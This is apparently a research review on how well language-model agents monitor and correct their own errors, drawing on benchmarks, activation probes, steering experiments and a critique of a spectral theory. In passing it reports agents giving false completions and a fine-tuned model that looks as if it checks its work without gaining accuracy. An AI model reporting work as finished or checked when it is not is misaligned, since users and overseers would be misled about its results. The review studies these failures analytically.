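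Hu and colleagues' method gives some evidence that Qwen3.5-35B-A3B already had the skills to recover from errors. To create their training examples, they first asked the model to repair each failed run, with a hint that identified the wrong step. If that failed, they added the evidence of the error and the data it had affected. They used a stronger model only when Qwen never succeeded, and they removed the hints from the training examples. In the cases where Qwen succeeded, it could already repair the damage once it was told where the error was.

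## Do models lack a way to monitor themselves?

Models can monitor themselves to some extent, but unreliably. Experiments on their internal activations have found signals that form even when the model isn't prompted to check its work, and that influence whether it reconsiders. But these signals reflect what the model treats as correct, which is often wrong. No study has shown that training can't improve these signals, but the measured gains are small.

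### Monitoring and control

Nelson and Narens's (1990) framework for studying human memory divides mental activity into an object level, which does the task, and a meta level, which oversees it. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta level, and control is the flow of instructions in the other direction. For example, a student is monitoring when she judges that she hasn't yet learned a list of words, and exercising control when she then decides to study it for longer.

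The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Metacognition* describes the meta level as containing a simulation of the object level. The meta level's judgements can be wrong. For example, people who reason in a hurry may treat how easily an answer comes to mind as a sign that it is correct. Unreliable monitoring is not unique to language models.

Self-monitoring in an agent means tracking whether its actions are correct and making progress, and using that to decide what to do. An agent that accepts an out-of-date price fails at monitoring, while one that notes its approach isn't working but continues with it fails at control. Behaviour alone doesn't always show which has failed. For example, an agent that repeats a failed call still in its context may have overlooked the failure or found nothing better to try.

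The claim that models lack self-monitoring has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that they monitor themselves unreliably, which the silent errors and false completions in earlier sections already support. The strong version is that more training with current methods, imitation and reinforcement learning, can't fix this. Tests of current models can't establish the strong version, because the failures could occur simply because nobody has trained the skill. Establishing it would require evidence that models still can't monitor themselves after training that should have taught them to.

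### Judging their own work

Agents find other people's mistakes more easily than their own. *Do LLMs Catch Their Own Mistakes?* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents ReflecTool-Bench, a set of 968 conversations in which an assistant uses tools on a user's behalf, covering 10 subject areas and 88 tools. The conversations contain inserted user and assistant errors. A model diagnoses errors in somebody else's conversation in one task, and finds and repairs mistakes in its own earlier tool use in the other. The 12 models reliably identified user errors but struggled with assistant errors, and they did much worse on their own conversations than on other people's.

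This extends the blind spot Tsui found from short questions to tool use, though the comparison is less well controlled. Users and assistants probably make different kinds of mistakes, and the assistant's may be harder to spot. The task on the model's own conversations also requires the model to fix the mistake, so part of the drop may come from difficulty fixing mistakes rather than noticing them.

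A model's own errors may also be harder to spot because they are the ones it finds most plausible. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 general-knowledge questions and got 75.5% right. When then shown each answer and asked whether it was correct, Gemma accepted 98% of its correct answers and 68% of its wrong ones. At those rates, out of 1,000 answers it would flag about 78 of the 245 wrong ones and about 15 of the correct ones, so its warnings would usually be right, but it would miss about 167 errors.

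Accepting too much can mean that a model can't tell right from wrong or that it is too ready to say yes. A measure called $d'$ separates the two:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $H$ is the share of correct answers that the model accepts, $F$ is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, and $z$ converts a share into standard deviations of a normal distribution. A model that can't tell correct answers from wrong ones has a $d'$ of 0. Becoming more lenient raises both $H$ and $F$ but need not change $d'$.

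Gemma's $d'$ was 1.67 for its own answers. When Kumaran and colleagues supplied the wrong answers, it ranged from 2.57 for plausible ones to 5.08 for unrelated ones. Gemma always gave the answer it rated most likely, so its own errors were the wrong answers that were hardest for it to reject. This could explain much of the difference between natural and supplied errors, even if Gemma is not especially bad at spotting its own mistakes. It can't explain Tsui's result, because Tsui placed the same error in both positions.

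Noticing an error is only part of monitoring. *BenchTrace* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B on recorded moments from agent runs, asking whether there was an error, where it was and what caused it. The models got the first question wrong in only 6% of cases, but answered all three correctly in fewer than 30%.

Models don't always act on their own critiques either. In *Illusions of reflection* (2025), eight leading models wrote test questions for a scientific study under fixed rules, criticised their own work and revised it. They produced an average of about one valid question at the first attempt, and reflection brought only modest gains. The revised versions often broke the same rule again, and reasoning models did no better than the others.

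### False alarms in code repair

A model can also see errors that aren't there. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) had two small models repeatedly review 40 human solutions, some correct and some faulty, to each of 20 programming-contest problems. In each round, the model saw only the current program, without tests or any record of earlier edits. In one version of the experiment, it rewrote the whole file. In the other, it either fixed the single most important bug or replied that there were none. Hidden tests then showed whether the program was correct.

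The table gives the results when the models always chose the most likely token. The damage rate comes from runs that started with a correct program and the repair rate from runs that started with a faulty one.

| Model and type of edit | Correct programs broken, per round | Faulty programs repaired, per round | Share that must be faulty for a round to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, single fix | 29.3% | 2.3% | 93% |
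| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whole file | 16.5% | 10.1% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, single fix | 42.4% | 0.4% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, whole file | 9.9% | 1.9% | 84% |

The last column follows from the other two. If a share $w$ of the programs is faulty, a round with repair rate $\alpha$ and damage rate $\beta$ repairs $w\alpha$ of them and breaks $(1-w)\beta$. It therefore increases the number of correct programs only if

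$$w > \frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}$$

These thresholds are rough because both rates are averages over many rounds, and the first review of a program may go better than the tenth. Still, a developer who ran Gemini's single-fix review on code that was mostly correct would end up with worse code.

Some runs never settled on one version of the code. In one, Gemini removed a "+ 1" from a calculation and put it back in the next round, each time describing the existing line as a bug. Its explanation for the removal even supported keeping the "+ 1". The prompt contained no history, so the model could not see that it was undoing its own work. This is another loop caused by a missing record of an action.

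Wang-Lin and colleagues suggest that the models recognise only one way of writing a correct program and treat other correct versions as faulty. This would explain why rewriting the whole file, which lets the model use the version it recognises throughout, did less damage than single fixes. But both models are weak by late-2026 standards, and a coding agent can normally run tests before it keeps a change.

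Gemma accepted too many of its own answers, while these two models rejected too many correct programs. Telling all three to be more doubtful would help Gemma but make the other two worse. All three need to get better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

### The Spectral Origins theory

One theory tries to explain mathematically why producing a token would hide its error from the model. Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, treat an error as a small disturbance in the model's internal state that passes from each token to the next. The matrix $J_t$ describes how a disturbance in the state at the token before $t$ changes the state at token $t$. Multiplying these matrices together gives the effect of a disturbance over $T$ tokens:

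$$F_T = J_T \cdots J_2 J_1$$

The spectral radius $\rho$ is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of $F_T$. If it is below 1, applying $F_T$ repeatedly makes any disturbance die out. Petrova and Vejsiu argue that the blind spot occurs exactly when $\rho \ge 1$. The error then persists in the state from which the model predicts its next token, so the mistaken continuation looks at least as likely as the correct one. They make four assumptions:

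- A single step can magnify a disturbance only by a limited factor.
- The state at each token is the state at the previous token plus an update.
- The largest eigenvalue occurs only once.
- Each update during reinforcement learning changes the model by a limited amount.

The second assumption doesn't describe ordinary language models. Nearly all of them are transformers, in which updates add up from layer to layer within one token. Later tokens take in information from earlier ones through a separate mechanism called attention. The matrix $F_T$ therefore doesn't represent how an error in the text affects what follows.

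The theory also depends on treating the model's own error as a disturbance in its state and someone else's error as text that the model reads. But a model also reads its own tokens as text, and Tsui's experiments don't contain this difference, because the experimenter wrote the error in both cases.

The account of why "Wait" helps has a further problem. According to Petrova and Vejsiu, a word triggers correction if its relative effect on the model's state, $\kappa$, satisfies

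$$\kappa > \frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

When $\rho$ is 1 or more, the right-hand side is zero or negative, so any word should work. Yet the theory places the blind spot in exactly this range. To account for the effect of "Wait", the paper uses $\rho = 0.95$, but under its own theorem there is no blind spot to remove at that value.

Their measurements do show a pattern. Two ordinary models had a $\rho$ above 1 and blind spots of 64.2% and 61.5%, while two reasoning models had a $\rho$ below 1 and blind spots of 9.8% and 7.4%. Four models of two kinds can't show that $\rho$ is the cause, because the two kinds also differ in their training. (The main results also give 64.5% as the starting rate across the same four models, although these four rates average 35.7%.)

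Even if the theory were sound, it would count against the strong claim, because it predicts that reinforcement learning brings $\rho$ below 1 and so removes the blind spot. But one of the two reasoning models, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, learned by imitating R1's text, which fits the data hypothesis better than the idea that reinforcement learning is needed.

### Signals inside the model

Kumaran and colleagues also looked for Gemma's verdict in its activations. They trained a probe, a simple formula that predicts an outcome from activations, using those at the line break right after each answer. Gemma processes this line break before the request to check the answer, so anything the probe finds there doesn't depend on that request.

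The researchers tested whether the probe could separate the wrong answers Gemma would later flag from those it would accept. They measured how often the probe ranked a random flagged answer above a random accepted one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probe scored 0.958, while the best combination of outward signs, such as Gemma's stated confidence, scored 0.715.

An intervention showed that the signal can affect the verdict. Replacing the answer's tokens with averages reduced $d'$ from 1.17 to 0.09 on 1,000 questions. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone, in one middle layer, recovered about 74% of the loss. Erasing only those activations had no effect, because the last token of the answer carried the same information. Qwen2.5-7B gave similar results.

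This is good evidence against a complete lack of self-monitoring, but it doesn't show that Gemma has hidden information about the errors it misses. The probe predicts Gemma's verdict, not whether the answer is true, and Gemma labels most wrong answers as correct. Only one result points to information that Gemma's output doesn't reveal. Among 856 wrong answers that Gemma went on to change, another probe predicted which changes would succeed with a score of 0.614, only modestly above chance, while the outward signs did no better than guessing.

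Control worked better than monitoring in this experiment. Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it had flagged, compared with 27% of those it had accepted. In both groups, only about a third of the new answers were right, so missing knowledge also limited correction.

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) found a signal that operates during longer work. They built 300 conversations in which a model has to guess a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", from feedback of +1 or −1. They compared Qwen3-8B's activations just before and just after the text satisfied the rule, and averaged the differences to get a direction that they interpret as the model's estimate of whether it is on the right track.

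On competition maths problems, the estimate dropped just before the model reconsidered something. The model reconsidered more often when Jiang and colleagues pushed its activations towards a low estimate, and less often when they pushed them towards a high one. The model therefore seems to use the estimate to decide whether to continue. The estimate was also higher for correct programs than for damaged ones, but the difference was clearer for programs with shuffled lines than for those with realistic bugs.

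Training can distort the signal. Jiang and colleagues trained copies of the model to prefer an arbitrary word, such as "grapefruit", over other words in a list. The estimate rose when the model used its preferred word. When they asked it to use that word when naming the parts of a program, it wrote shorter programs with fewer comments, as it did when they raised the estimate directly. Ordinary fine-tuning also raised the estimate on the kind of task the model had trained on. The strong claim needs to account for these effects of training on self-monitoring. They also suggest that training that rewards success might make an agent more confident without making it better at recognising failure.

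Adjusting such a signal doesn't make it more accurate. Wang-Lin and colleagues found a similar direction in Qwen2.5-7B that separates programs the model confidently judges faulty from those it confidently judges correct. When they steered the model against this direction, it stopped editing, so it kept every correct program intact but repaired none of the faulty ones. The steering changed how readily the model reported bugs, but not how well it detected them. In one example, the model judged a program that printed "Hello, Word!" to be correct.

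### Self-checks in a crowded context

Text unrelated to the task can also affect how much a model monitors itself. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, gave reasoning models 400 olympiad maths problems, either alone or after a long extract from Shakespeare's plays. The extract reduced Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning from 28,771 tokens per problem to 16,415. On another set of problems, Qwen3-32B's reasoning was 12% shorter before its first candidate answer and 36% shorter after it, where a model would check its work.

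To rule out differences in the reasoning itself, Rodionov and colleagues removed the last 64 tokens from pieces of finished reasoning and let the model write 64 new ones. The model ended its reasoning there in 21% of cases without irrelevant text in the context, and in 46% with 16,000 tokens of it. It also gave its highest confidence rating to 62% of a set of partial solutions without irrelevant text, and to 90% of the same solutions with it. The irrelevant text therefore affected the model's judgement of its work as well as its habit of checking.

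The researchers then took the reasoning written after the extract, added "Wait, let's check everything again" and let two models continue.

| Condition | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Problem alone | 72.7% | 74.5% |
| Problem after irrelevant text | 67.0% | 67.8% |
| Told to check again, irrelevant text kept | 68.3% | 68.5% |
| Told to check again, irrelevant text removed | 71.8% | 69.3% |

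With the irrelevant text still in the context, the instruction recovered less than a quarter of Gemma's lost accuracy and about a tenth of Qwen's. The same instruction helped Gemma much more without that text. A prompt can therefore restart checking, but how well the model checks still depends on the context.

Fine-tuning restored the length of a model's reasoning more than its accuracy. Rodionov and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo-3-7B on reasoning examples, most of which began with irrelevant text. With 32,000 tokens of irrelevant text in the context, the model's reasoning averaged 1,908 tokens before the training and 2,806 after it, close to the 2,869 it wrote for a problem alone. Its accuracy was still 2.3 percentage points lower than on the problem alone, compared with 3.1 points before the training. When the irrelevant text took the form of earlier conversation, the gap grew from 5.4 points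 before the training to 6.3 after it.

This is some of the better evidence for a deeper lack, since the model learned to look as if it was checking without getting the full benefit. It is far from proof, because the training used only imitation, on a tenth of one dataset and in a small model, and the problems were not agent tasks. But an agent's context does fill up with old results during a run. If these have the same effect as the Shakespeare text, an agent will check its work least thoroughly late in a run, when it may have the most errors to find.

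### Results that would separate the explanations

The data hypothesis and the strong claim predict the same behavior from current models, so only their predictions about training can distinguish them. Suppose a developer trains an agent on a large and varied set of examples in which it recovers from its own errors.

| Test after the training | If only examples were missing | If this training can't teach monitoring |
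|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar tools and environments | Recovery improves there too | Gains stay close to the training tasks |
| Silent errors | The agent notices more, without more false alarms | It notices more only by doubting everything more |
| The agent's own errors | They improve about as much as inserted ones | Mainly inserted errors improve |
| More examples | Recovery keeps rising | Recovery levels off while many detectable errors remain |

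*ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026) partly tests the first and third rows. Li and Cai first measured how Qwen3-8B handled its own errors on two tool-use benchmarks, with another language model as judge. The agent made at least one error in 83.7% of runs. It later repaired 18.7% of its wrong steps, and repaired every error in only 14.2% of the runs that had any.

Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced the number of errors but barely changed these repair rates. By contrast, Zhu, Jin and colleagues trained a model that clearly recovered better, but most of their evidence came from inserted errors that were visible in test results or the state of a game.

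Li and Cai then trained the agent on recovery itself. They looked for points where two attempts at a task had diverged and one had done worse, or where an attempt had started to loop. A stronger model wrote a hint, and the agent continued from the saved state with the hint in its context. The training reinforced the agent's new actions according to how much they improved the result. Li and Cai removed the hint from the context during each update so that the agent would learn to recover without one.

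The training tasks came from a different collection of simulated environments than the two benchmarks, so the test covers transfer to unfamiliar settings. The agent repaired a share of its wrong steps 2.5 percentage points higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning, and the share of runs in which it repaired every error was 2.7 points higher. Some of the skill therefore carried over, as the data hypothesis predicts, but the agent still left roughly four in five of its wrong steps unrepaired. The true improvement may be somewhat larger, because the training also prevented errors and the remaining ones may have been harder to repair. Results from one small model and one method can't show whether the gains would level off with more training.

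Li and Cai didn't measure silent errors separately or count false alarms, and a test of monitoring needs both. In Kraishan's experiment, agents flagged a problem after 58.8% of silent errors and after 26.8% of calls that had worked, which gives a $d'$ of 0.84. For reported errors, $d'$ was 1.98. If training raised the rate for silent errors to 75% and the false alarm rate to 43%, the agent would catch many more errors, but its $d'$ would be 0.85. It would flag more calls without getting any better at telling wrong results from right ones.
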